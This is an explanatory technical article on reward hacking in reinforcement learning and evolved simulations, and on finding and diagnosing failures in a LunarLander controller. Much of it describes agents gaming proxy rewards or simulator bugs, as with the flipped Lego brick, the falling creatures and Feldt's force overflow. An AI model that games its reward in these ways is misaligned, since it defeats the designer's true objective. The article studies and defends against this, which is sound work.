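Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. They added rewards for intermediate steps, such as grasping the brick. In one version, the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, so the arm flipped the brick over. They list this among the unexpected failures they had while designing the reward.

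In the version people usually retell, the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which is zero when the brick sits upright on the table. Stacking the brick on another of the same size raises its underside by one brick height, and so does turning it upside down. The flip earns the same reward as stacking with a much simpler movement. With a discount factor below 1, the flip also has a higher discounted return if the arm can do it sooner.

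### When the repair creates another loophole

Similar cases occur in evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each over a whole simulated run, and makes altered copies of the best ones. It needs no reward at each step, but like reinforcement learning, it maximises a number that a designer chose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such accounts from the researchers involved.

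In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Falling over moves a rigid creature's centre of gravity sideways by about half its height, so doubling its height roughly doubles its score, even without working limbs (calculated). Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

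Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and had to change his score more than once:

| Score | What evolved | Why it scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Sometimes a tall tower that stood still | Its centre of gravity was already high |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A heavy head on a long pole, which fell and swung its foot into the air | The foot rose about as far as the pole was long |

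Creatures that actually jumped were about 15 cm tall and cleared about 7 cm. The falling poles scored nearly ten times better. The printed results surprised Krcah, but he discovered the trick only when he watched the creatures move. His second score measured a change in height, which closed the first loophole, but it didn't check whether the creature had left the ground.

### The aircraft that stopped with no force

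A case from 1997 is closer to landing, and the flaw was in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved programs to control an arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft with a cable. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced programs that stopped even heavy bombers nearly perfectly. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator's physics.

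The programs braked with a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A force of zero counted as no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so a violent stop received a perfect score.

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, explains how such a score worked in a later experiment. Each program received penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres or the forces exceeded set limits, including 2.8 g on the pilot. A perfect program had a total penalty of zero. To stop within 335 metres from 100 metres per second, the fastest approach in the tests, an aircraft must slow at an average of at least 1.5 g (calculated), so a recorded force of zero on an aircraft that had stopped could not be correct.

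If the 1997 version also penalised overruns, the simulator must have used a large force to stop the aircraft and recorded a different one for the score, because an aircraft with no force on it would have run past the end of the cable.

Lehman and colleagues cite Feldt's 1998 paper for the overflow, but it doesn't appear there. Feldt also places the system on a runway, while Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The best of Feldt's 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 tests, which suggests that this loophole was closed by then. Feldt does warn that the evaluation software must be free of errors, because it judges every program.

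The story therefore rests on an account published about 20 years later. Feldt is one of its many co-authors, so the outline is probably reliable, but the exact mechanism is less certain. The account describes a floating-point overflow in which large numbers "roll over" to zero, but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity. A faulty conversion to a whole number could explain the difference.

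### Energy from rounding time

Other exploits depend on errors in how the simulator calculates motion over time. Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up quickly for fast ones.

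A weight on a spring shows the effect. In its simplest form, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy at every step by

1 + (ω·Δt)²

where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of a fiftieth of a second, a weight oscillating at 2 radians per second takes about 430 steps to double its energy. At 20 radians per second, it takes about five (calculated). A search that favours speed will therefore favour twitching. A similar integration error caused the false rotation in the low-gravity robot study by Rudin and colleagues.

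In another project that Lehman and colleagues describe, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The physics engine then pushed these cells out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The designers raised the minimum body size, increased damping at the ground and changed the time-step rule.

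This loophole required control over the time step, which a LunarLander policy doesn't have. But a landing simulator also has to calculate contact with the ground, and errors in that calculation could let a policy earn reward for a landing that would break a real craft.

### When a reward is hackable

These examples all involve a reward that training maximises, the proxy, and another measure that the designer cares about, the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the relation between them. A proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two policies A and B for which

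proxy return of A < proxy return of B

true return of A > true return of B

Two LunarLander flights from the earlier calculations fit this definition. Let the true reward be 1 for coming to rest between the flags and 0 otherwise, and suppose each policy always flies the same way.

| Policy | Proxy return (points) | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A: lands on the pad after a long, fuel-hungry descent | 185 | 1 |
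| B: lands beside the pad | 215 | 0 |

Switching from policy A to policy B raises the score by 30 points, but the lander no longer lands on the pad, so LunarLander's reward is hackable. Training won't necessarily end with policy B, because an efficient landing on the pad scores about 260, more than either policy, and a learner that finds it wouldn't raise its score by landing elsewhere.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that a pair of rewards is almost always hackable if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random. The only exceptions are when one reward gives every policy the same expected return or when both rewards rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights and later occurrences discounted. Both returns are therefore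 linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, or one is constant, some small shift in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

A proxy reward can be unhackable without being trivial when the set of policies is finite. A designer who has trained ten landers can rank them by return and by landing rate, then check whether any pair is in reversed order between the two rankings. If no pair is reversed, the reward is unhackable for those ten policies, but adding an eleventh could create a reversed pair.

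### More capable learners

If a loophole is hard to find, a weak learner may never reach it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea in four simulated environments with deliberately misspecified rewards. They varied the size of the policy network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return than less capable ones.

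In a traffic simulation, a policy controlled a car joining a busy highway. The proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depended on average travel time. Policies with smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the traffic on the highway. Policies with larger networks stopped the car before it merged, so the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast while the stopped car stayed where it was. Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions, because they are hard to predict from smaller networks, whose behaviour looks sound.

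A landing reward that works with a small network or a short training run could therefore fail with a larger network or a longer run. Later evidence on this is mixed. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report that hacking usually appeared partway through training, between episodes 200 and 800, and suggest that agents had by then become capable enough to find exploits.

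But in their comparison of algorithms, the rate of hacking had no simple relationship to capability. The older algorithm A3C had the highest rate, at 26.4% of expert-labelled episodes, and SAC had the lowest, at 17.8%. They attribute this to A3C's more aggressive exploration and SAC's more cautious updates.

### Detecting hacks automatically

Shihab and colleagues studied 15 environments, four of which simulate walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. None is a landing task. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them and in 16.2% of the MuJoCo episodes. The researchers compared these labels with those of six automatic detectors. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that the experts also labelled as hacking, and recall is the share of hacking episodes that the detector flagged.

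| Category | What the detector looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | An unusual ratio of training reward to true objective | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Reward tampering | A statistically unusual pattern of rewards | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| Proxy optimisation | A weaker correlation between training reward and true objective | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | 77.6% | 81.2% |
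| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the normal range | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Wireheading | Unauthorised changes to the reward calculation | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| All six combined | A weighted vote | 78.4% | 81.7% |

The combined rates imply that, across all the labelled episodes, the detectors found about 375 of 459 hacks and wrongly flagged 103 normal episodes, about 6% of all the normal ones. If a lander hacked its reward in only 1% of flights and the error rates stayed the same, just 12% of the flagged flights would be real hacks, so a designer would have to watch about eight flagged flights, on average, to find one (all figures calculated).

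The detectors for specification gaming and proxy optimisation matter most. Removing either lowers the combined F1 score, which averages precision and recall, from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector lowers it by at most 0.013. Both need a measurement of the true objective during training. For the boat, that would have meant recording its progress around the course, and a person could have seen the problem from that record without a detector. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined true objective.

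The choice of objective also affects the rates of reward hacking. The paper describes the true objective for the MuJoCo robots as energy efficiency, but the usual rewards for these robots mainly favour moving forward fast. A robot that runs fast but wastes energy may therefore count as hacking, even if its designer only wanted speed. In a separate simulated robot task with a trade-off between speed and precision, the policies gained 78% in speed and lost 43% in precision.

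The study's 15,247 episodes cover 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds, which works out to about 20 episodes per training run if every combination was run. Hacking that emerges between episodes 200 and 800 could not appear in runs that short, so the episodes must be a sample from longer runs. The paper doesn't explain how they were selected, so its percentages may not represent whole runs.

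For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues used agreement between at least three detectors as the label. They warn that this is circular and don't use those episodes to measure accuracy. They give the ensemble's area under the ROC curve, which measures its overall ability to separate hacking from normal episodes, as 0.808 in the tables but 0.863 in a figure caption.

In a further 600 training runs, the researchers varied the reward. Hacking was 31.2% lower with rewards closely aligned to the true objective and 18.7% lower with frequent rewards than with rare ones. The first result is nearly true by definition, since hacking means that the reward and the objective diverge. The second seems to conflict with the bicycle and boat examples, where frequent rewards created the loophole. Frequent rewards reduced hacking further when they were also well aligned, which may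 explain the difference. The study's combined countermeasures cut hacking by 54.6% but reduced performance by 9.1%, and Shihab and colleagues expect worse results outside controlled experiments.

### What should count as reward hacking

Some researchers use the term "reward hacking" more broadly than others. Shihab and colleagues define it as exploiting "flaws, ambiguities, or unintended shortcuts" in the reward, but their categories are broader. One of them, objective misalignment, includes a navigation agent that takes an inefficient path, which could just as easily result from incomplete training. Excluding that category would lower their overall rate of reward hacking from 21.3% to about 17.3%, calculated on the assumption that each episode belongs to only one category.

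They also count exploits of physics bugs as reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues separate these exploits from badly chosen scores because designers fix the two in different places. The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers a physics bug only if the true reward is calculated from something the bug hasn't corrupted. In Feldt's case, a true reward based on the recorded force would also have given a perfect score.

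In the weather study by Chowdhury and Joshi, some leaning rockets counted as successes. Their landings are reward hacking in the broad sense, because they earned high returns and a designer would not want them, but not in the narrow sense, because the reward favoured upright landings and only the success rule ignored tilt.

The weather study's reward did have a flaw, the mild penalty for leaving the workspace, but its policy apparently never exploited it.

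The narrower meaning of reward hacking is more useful to someone repairing a controller, because it requires evidence that the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended one. Ng's test can supply that evidence. The bicycle is still hard to classify, because its reward had an obvious flaw, but at γ = 0.99 a straight ride to a distant goal would have earned more than circling.

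## How are failures found and traced to a cause?

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its flights. The chance of seeing no failures in n random flights is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A failure that happens once in 10,000 flights therefore takes about 30,000 flights to find. At 300 steps per flight, that is 9 million steps of LunarLander, about 17 times as many as PPO needed to reach 90% success in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*. (Figures in this section that come from no named study are calculated.)

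By the same formula, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 flights without a failure, and as high as 0.3% after 1,000.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more flights than seeing one failure. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, or a million flights at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair had halved that rate, a designer would need about 470,000 flights of each version.

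### What the average score hides

Ranking policies by average return can favour one that sometimes crashes. Suppose one policy scores 260 points in 99 flights out of 100 and crashes for −200 in the other, while a second policy lands every time for 250. The first averages about 255, so it ranks higher. If it crashed only once in 10,000 flights, the crash would lower its average by about 0.05 points, far less than the ordinary variation between tests.

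Adding a success rate to the score doesn't necessarily solve this. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, rated LunarLander controllers with

score = 0.6·R/200 + 0.2·(1 − min(C/100, 1)) + 0.2·S

where R is the average return, C is the average fuel use, and S is the share of flights that succeeded. They say that a score above 1 means every flight landed safely, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If four flights score 280 points and a fifth times out on the pad with 158, the average return is about 256. With a fuel use of 30, the controller scores 1.07 despite one failure in five.

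A designer therefore needs to log the physical quantities separately for every flight:

| Quantity to log | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Downward speed just before contact | Late braking |
| Sideways speed and distance from the pad | A lean reversed too late |
| Tilt and spin just before contact | A craft that was already tipping |
| Height and leg readings at a timeout | Hovering, or pulsing the engines on the ground |
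| Start of the final main-engine burn | The decision that set the landing speed |

Landing speed has to be measured at the step before contact, because the impact removes most of it. LunarLander's craft gains only 0.2 units per second in each step of free fall, so this reading is close to the impact speed. The worst values matter as well as the averages. Chowdhury and Joshi's success rule ignored tilt, but they recorded it separately, and those records showed that some rockets landed leaning.

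Saving the random seed of each flight lets a designer replay a crash.

### Searching where failures are likely

Random testing spends most of its flights on easy conditions. A tester can draw difficult conditions more often and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a starting condition x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

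estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failed flights

Suppose all failures come from 1% of the starting conditions, and the policy fails in 1% of the flights that start there. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, and a tester who samples starting conditions at random needs about 30,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Drawing half the flights from the dangerous 1% reduces that to about 600. The tester then gives each failure a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, to keep the estimate of the overall rate correct on average.

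In the rocket study, choosing tests by a single known variable, the weather, would have given a smaller gain. Testing only in the worst fifth of the weather scale would have produced failures 3.6 times as often as testing across the whole range.

Rare failures are hard to find because testers don't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues address this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Weaker versions of a policy, saved earlier in training, fail often, so a tester can train a second network on their flights to predict which starting conditions lead to a crash, then concentrate tests of the final policy on those conditions. This works only if the final policy still tends to fail under the same conditions, so some test flights should continue to sample the ordinary range.

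Adaptive stress testing, associated with Lee, Kochenderfer and others, searches for sequences of disturbances that make a controller fail. A second learner chooses the disturbances at each step. It earns reward when the controller fails and loses reward for improbable choices, so it looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure.

Because the search penalizes improbable disturbances, it favors a long run of small, unlucky pushes over a single enormous one. If gusts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a gust of size x has a penalty of x²/(2σ²). One gust of 10σ has a penalty of 50, while 25 gusts of 0.4σ in the same direction push the craft just as hard overall and have a total penalty of 2. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a lunar lander, but limited the size of its disturbances and how quickly they could change.

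Fuzzing searches for failures without training a second learner. The program keeps a pool of starting states, makes a small random change to one of them, and runs the policy from the new state. If the run scores worse than before or passes through unfamiliar states, the program adds the new starting state to the pool. Over many rounds, the pool tends to fill with states that are more likely to lead to failure. MDPFuzz applies this method to controllers that make a sequence of decisions.

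### Failures that the controller could have avoided

A search for failures will also find impossible tasks. From LunarLander's starting height of 9.4 units, an upright craft at average full thrust can stop before hitting the ground only if it starts out falling slower than about 11.9 units per second. If a fuzzer starts the craft faster than that, the crash is not evidence of a flaw in the policy.

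Eniser and colleagues distinguish crashes that are the policy's fault from unavoidable ones by making a state easier and checking that the policy still succeeds. This doesn't require knowing the best way to fly, because if the policy lands from the harder state but crashes from the easier one, a landing was possible and the policy is at fault.

The test depends on choosing a change that makes the task easier. LunarLander's craft starts above the centre of the pad, so a smaller sideways push at the start should help. For a craft that starts to one side, removing a push towards the pad could make the landing harder.

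The rocket study may contain an example of this kind of fault. Its policy failed in 1.16% of flights in calm air but only 0.92% of flights in mild weather (severity 0.2 to 0.4). The difference is small and could be partly due to chance. Rerunning the 177 failed calm flights from the same starting positions in mild weather would show how many of them the policy could have landed.

### Finding the moment that caused a crash

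A recorded crash contains hundreds of states, most of which had little to do with the outcome. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives a method for finding the state that caused the crash. The method uses philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition of cause, which extends earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to systems with random behaviour.

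The method starts with a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to the next. A state c counts as a cause of the failure if

probability of failing by way of c > probability of failing without c

The inequality has to hold against every alternative run that shares the background conditions the analyst keeps fixed. In the paper's example, a car has to climb out of a valley. It fails through one particular state with probability 0.345 and without passing through that state with probability 0.15, so the state is a cause.

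The printed formula doesn't quite match this example because it gives the probability of reaching c when some failure is still possible from there, without multiplying by the probability of that failure. A state that most flights pass through safely could then qualify as a cause. The example's calculation is more sensible, and an analyst applying the method should check which one the code uses.

A general-purpose logic solver searches for a state that meets the condition. To save time, the method first groups similar states and calculates the lowest possible probability of failure with the candidate cause and the highest possible probability without it. If the lowest probability with the cause is larger than the highest without it, the candidate is also a cause in the full model. If not, the method splits a group and tries again. On the largest lander model, with 47,915 states, grouping reduced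 the solving time from 39 seconds to about 10. On one smaller lander model, it nearly tripled the time with one way of choosing which group to split.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues applied the method to a LunarLander policy trained with PPO. The method identified a state in which the craft was to the right of the pad, descending, moving back to the left and firing its main engine. A very similar state, slightly higher and closer to the pad, led to failure with probability 0.76, while another alternative state never led to failure.

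These probabilities are weak evidence of how PPO landers usually fail, because the researchers added noise to the states and assigned the transition probabilities at random. They did this because the benchmark's dynamics were too predictable for the method. The causal state has a horizontal position of 1.32, but a standard LunarLander episode ends when that reading reaches 1. Either the model uses a different scale, or the noise produced a state in which the real simulator would have ended the episode. The published description of the state also omits the lander's tilt, so the direction of the thrust is unknown.

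In the paper's aircraft example, a simulated F-16 has to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet without exceeding limits on the forces on the pilot. The causal state, at 1,293 feet after a rapid climb, always leads to failure, while a similar state at 1,241 feet leads to failure with probability 0.19. After the rapid climb, the autopilot corrects sharply with the elevator, and the correction exceeds a force limit.

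A designer can run a simpler version of this analysis in a simulator by saving the craft's state at regular intervals during a crashed flight, then having a reliable controller take over from each saved state. The latest state from which that controller still lands is the end of the recoverable part of the flight, and the mistake came soon afterwards or was already under way. Because LunarLander's thrust is random, each takeover needs a few repetitions. If a state led to failure with probability 0.76, five landings in a row would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

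### Are the commands becoming unstable?

Some failures begin in the controller's commands before they show in the craft's path. Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, describe a way to detect growing or oscillating commands. Their controller calculates each action from the previous one:

1. A small network, trained in advance, converts the previous action into a longer list of numbers, z.
2. The policy network reads the craft's state and produces a matrix, A.
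3. The controller replaces z with (I + A)·z, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Another small network converts the result back into an engine command.

The spectral radius of I + A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, shows whether the commands tend to grow or shrink in a given state. If it stayed at 1.1, z could grow by a factor of 2.6 in ten steps, while at 0.9 z would eventually shrink. Complex eigenvalues indicate oscillation. A designer can also calculate the spectral radius for states the craft has not visited, to map the regions where the commands become unstable.

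Li and Maulik tested this on a version of LunarLander in which the craft had to hover. They removed the landing bonus, gave 0.2 points per step for staying up, and subtracted 300 for touching the ground. In three of the four flights they show, the craft moved from unstable regions into more stable ones. In the fourth, it entered a highly unstable region and crashed.

They report that instability appeared several steps before any visible change in the craft's motion and reliably predicted crashes. The published evidence is thin. They did not measure how far in advance the warning came or how often it was a false alarm, and they leave both to future work.

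High values are also normal in some successful controllers. The value for a simulated cart balancing a pole stayed close to 1 throughout, and a two-legged robot walked successfully with values well above 1. A lander that has to reverse its lean quickly may produce high values without being in danger.

The method can also miss failures. A policy that always commands no thrust has stable commands but still crashes, and Li and Maulik warn that stable commands do not guarantee a stable craft. The method is therefore better suited to oscillation and overcorrection than to late braking.

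The paper also defines the measure inconsistently. The text uses the spectral radius of I + A, but the algorithm calculates the spectral radius of A alone. If A were the single number 0.5, the algorithm would return 0.5 and classify the commands as stable, although the controller would multiply z by 1.5 at every step. A reproduction of the method should use I + A.

The analysis runs after training, but it requires a policy network that outputs the matrix. An ordinary PPO controller doesn't, so a designer would have to train a new one that does. The extra structure did not make these controllers land poorly. On the standard landing task, they averaged between 243 and 268 points depending on the length of z, compared with 225 for PPO and 273 for SAC.

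### Letting a language model watch the flight

Hu and colleagues automated both diagnosis and repair. Their method, MLES, represents the controller as a short Python program instead of a neural network. A multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text, rewrites the program using a picture of its flight.

The picture overlays partly transparent frames from one flight, taken at regular intervals, to show the craft's whole path and changing tilt. The prompt contains instructions to describe the picture, explain the program's weaknesses and write an improved version. A second kind of prompt is for adjusting the program's numerical settings, and two others, which don't include pictures, are for devising new strategies. The search keeps the 16 best programs and draws on them for the next round.

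With 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, MLES did better than PPO on the five starting conditions used in training but slightly worse on ten others:

| Method | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 |

All the learned controllers scored lower in testing than in training, which is unsurprising because the search used only five starting conditions. When Hu and colleagues chose each action by a vote among the 16 final programs, the test score rose to 0.901, but the training score fell to 1.032.

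The pictures seem to help, though less than one of the paper's experiments suggests. Removing both prompts that use pictures left the score at 0.629, no better than the starting program, but it also removed every prompt for improving an existing program. The search without pictures kept such prompts and reached 1.053, so it gives a fairer estimate of what the pictures add.

A smaller experiment compared ways of showing the model what happened during a flight. Over two rounds, the best program improved by 1.2% without any record of the flight, 3.6% with a list of coordinates, and 4.4% with a picture. The improvement was 2.4% when the prompt included the picture but did not ask for an analysis. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a detailed record, whatever its form, and asking it to explain the failure.

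None of these experiments checks whether the model's explanations are correct. A rewritten program can score higher even if the stated reason for the change was wrong. Because the program is readable, a human designer may be able to trace a crash to a particular line and test that line separately.

The pictures also showed a fault that did not lower the score. In a car-racing task, two programs earned a perfect 100 for covering the whole track. One followed a sensible line, while the other ran wide at the last turn and needed a large correction to return.

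### When performance collapses during training

Sometimes a policy lands reliably for much of its training and then suddenly starts to crash. Sullivan and colleagues study such drops in performance with reward surfaces, which plot the average return against the weights of the policy network. The PPO network that Hu and colleagues trained for LunarLander has about 270,000 weights, too many to show in one plot. Researchers can instead change the weights along one or two chosen directions and measure the return at each point.

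A landing task can easily have a cliff on this surface, where a small change in the weights causes a large fall in return. Suppose a policy lets LunarLander's craft fall from rest at the starting height and fires the main engine at the last possible moment, 5.4 units up. If an update delays the burn by three steps, the craft reaches the ground at 4.4 units per second instead of stopping. If that impact makes the hull touch the ground, the flight scores at least 250 points less. PPO limits how far each update changes action probabilities, but a small change in many actions can still have a large effect on the landing.

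To examine a collapse, a designer can save the weights before it, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and test the policy at several points between them:

θ = θ₀ + α·(θ₁ − θ₀), with α from 0 to 1

Each test should use the same starting positions and disturbances. If the return drops sharply within a short interval, an update probably crossed a cliff, and the touchdown speeds logged before and after the drop should show how the flight changed. Smaller updates may then help. A gradual decline suggests that training went in the wrong direction for longer.

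The score may also have dropped because the task became harder. Chowdhury and Joshi made the weather more severe during each stage of training, which could lower the score without any damage to the policy. Flying the old weights in the new conditions distinguishes a harder task from a damaged policy.

### A worked diagnosis: crashing fast in wind

This example uses invented flight counts and LunarLander's physics constants. A PPO policy trained in still air lands 98 of 100 flights in still air but only 70 of 100 in wind. In the logs of the 30 windy crashes, the craft was leaning at about 23° and descending at about 4 units per second. It was already firing its main engine at full thrust, so a failed engine is unlikely.

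**Is the reward at fault?** The designer runs the hand-written landing routine from the 30 starting positions where the policy failed, in the same wind, and compares its returns with the policy's, as in Ng's test for the hovering lander. Suppose the routine lands in 250 steps, while the policy crashes after 87. At γ = 0.99 and without shaping, the landing is worth about −8 points and the crash about −48. The landing earns the higher return, as it should, so the reward does not explain why the policy crashes instead of landing.

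**Did the optimisation fail?** The policy lands 98% of the time in the conditions it trained in, so the algorithm learned to land. The designer still trains four more policies with different random seeds. If only one of the five crashed in wind, the likely cause would be bad luck in training. But all five land reliably in still air and crash in wind. If the policy had trained in wind, the designer would need more runs for this check, because PPO's results in wind varied widely between training runs in the LunarLander study described earlier.

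**Is it distribution shift?** The designer trains a second group of policies in wind, and they land 92 of 100 windy flights. So of the 28 flights per hundred that the original policy lost, about 6 were lost because wind makes the task harder and about 22 because the policy wasn't trained in wind. With only 100 flights per group, the second figure could be from about 12 to 32, which is clearly above zero.

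**Is there a bug in the simulator or the observations?** A bug could make all the previous comparisons misleading, so the designer checks the readings against simple physics. When the craft falls freely with its engines off, its downward speed should increase by 0.2 units per second at each step, which changes the reading by 0.027. The tilt should change by about 0.05 radians per step for every unit of the spin reading. The readings pass both checks. LunarLander's known thruster fault changes the turning force by only about 4% at this tilt, too little to explain the crashes.

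| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | The crash scores as well as a good landing | The landing scores 40 points more |
| Failed optimisation | The policy also fails in its training conditions, or only some seeds fail | All five policies land in still air |
| Distribution shift | Training in wind removes most of the crashes | Landings rise from 70 to 92 |
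| Simulator or observation bug | Readings disagree with basic physics | The readings agree |

Distribution shift is the best explanation, but it doesn't identify the policy's specific mistake. The logs suggest that the policy starts its burn too late in wind. In still air, it falls freely and starts its burn 5.4 units above the ground, which is just high enough to stop an upright craft. In wind, the craft has to lean, and at 23° its net deceleration falls from 7.5 to 6.1 units per second squared. Starting the same burn at the same height then leaves the craft descending at 3.9 units per second when it reaches the ground, close to the speed in the logs.

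The designer can test this by replaying the 30 crashes and forcing the main engine to start three steps (0.06 seconds) earlier, which is enough to stop the craft according to the same calculation. If most of the flights now land, late braking was the cause. If they still crash, the explanation is wrong, even if it fits the logged speeds.

The reward also contributed, even though it passed its check. The fuel penalty made the late burn score about 25 points more in still air than a slower descent of 250 steps, so training favoured the late burn, which left no margin for wind.

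## How can the reward be repaired?

A designer may change a reward to alter which behaviour earns the most, or only to help the learner find the best behaviour sooner. The bicycle rode in circles because points meant only as guidance made circling worth more than reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of guidance that can't change which behaviour earns the most.

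### Guidance that leaves the best policies unchanged

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a score, its potential. At every step from a state s to the next state s′, the designer adds

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem says that a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

The reason is the same cancellation as in LunarLander's score, except that the factor γ makes it exact under discounting. Over a whole flight, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

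[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy cannot affect it. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, gives the proof in terms of action values. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

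Q(s, a) = E[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be the action value in the shaped task. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

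The cancellation works only if the potential is zero once the episode has ended. Otherwise a final potential is left over, and it may differ between a landing and a crash. Without discounting, the task must also be certain to end.

Conversely, according to course slides from Brown University (2024), any guidance that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every reward change that preserves the optimal policies, such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

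### How circling stops paying

Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that can move forwards or backwards along a short row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move, moving forward and then back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can therefore earn more by repeating these two moves forever than by reaching the goal.

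If the designer now gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 3 extra points, but a backward move loses an extra 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any guidance.

Discounting doesn't reopen the loophole if the formula includes γ. With γ = 0.99, a bicycle that leaves a position with potential 3 and returns two moves later gets a shaping reward of 0.99² × 3 − 3, or about −0.06 points. If it repeats this loop forever, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −3, which is −Φ(s₀), the same total as for every other route from the same start (calculated).

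### What happens in LunarLander

The code in *lunar_lander.py* pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. That equals the safe form plus a remainder:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)·Φ(s′)

A craft hovering 2 units above the pad has a potential of −30, and one standing upright in the middle of the pad has +20. This table gives their calculated shaping rewards per step at γ = 0.99.

| State | LunarLander's shaping | Safe form | Remainder |
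|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering at −30 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Standing at +20 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

LunarLander therefore gives the hovering craft 0.30 points less per step than the safe form would, which is more than the 0.17 points per step the craft loses for fuel. If the craft hovered forever, the discounted differences between the two forms would add up to −30 for any γ. For the standing craft, they would add up to +20. Those 20 points aren't enough to make pulsing the engines worthwhile, because coming to rest earns 100 points at once.

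Omitting γ changes the task, but here it happens to discourage hovering. It also favours early gains in potential. In *DreamLander*, descending first brought the craft closer to the target sooner, and the safe form, which includes γ, would remove that advantage.

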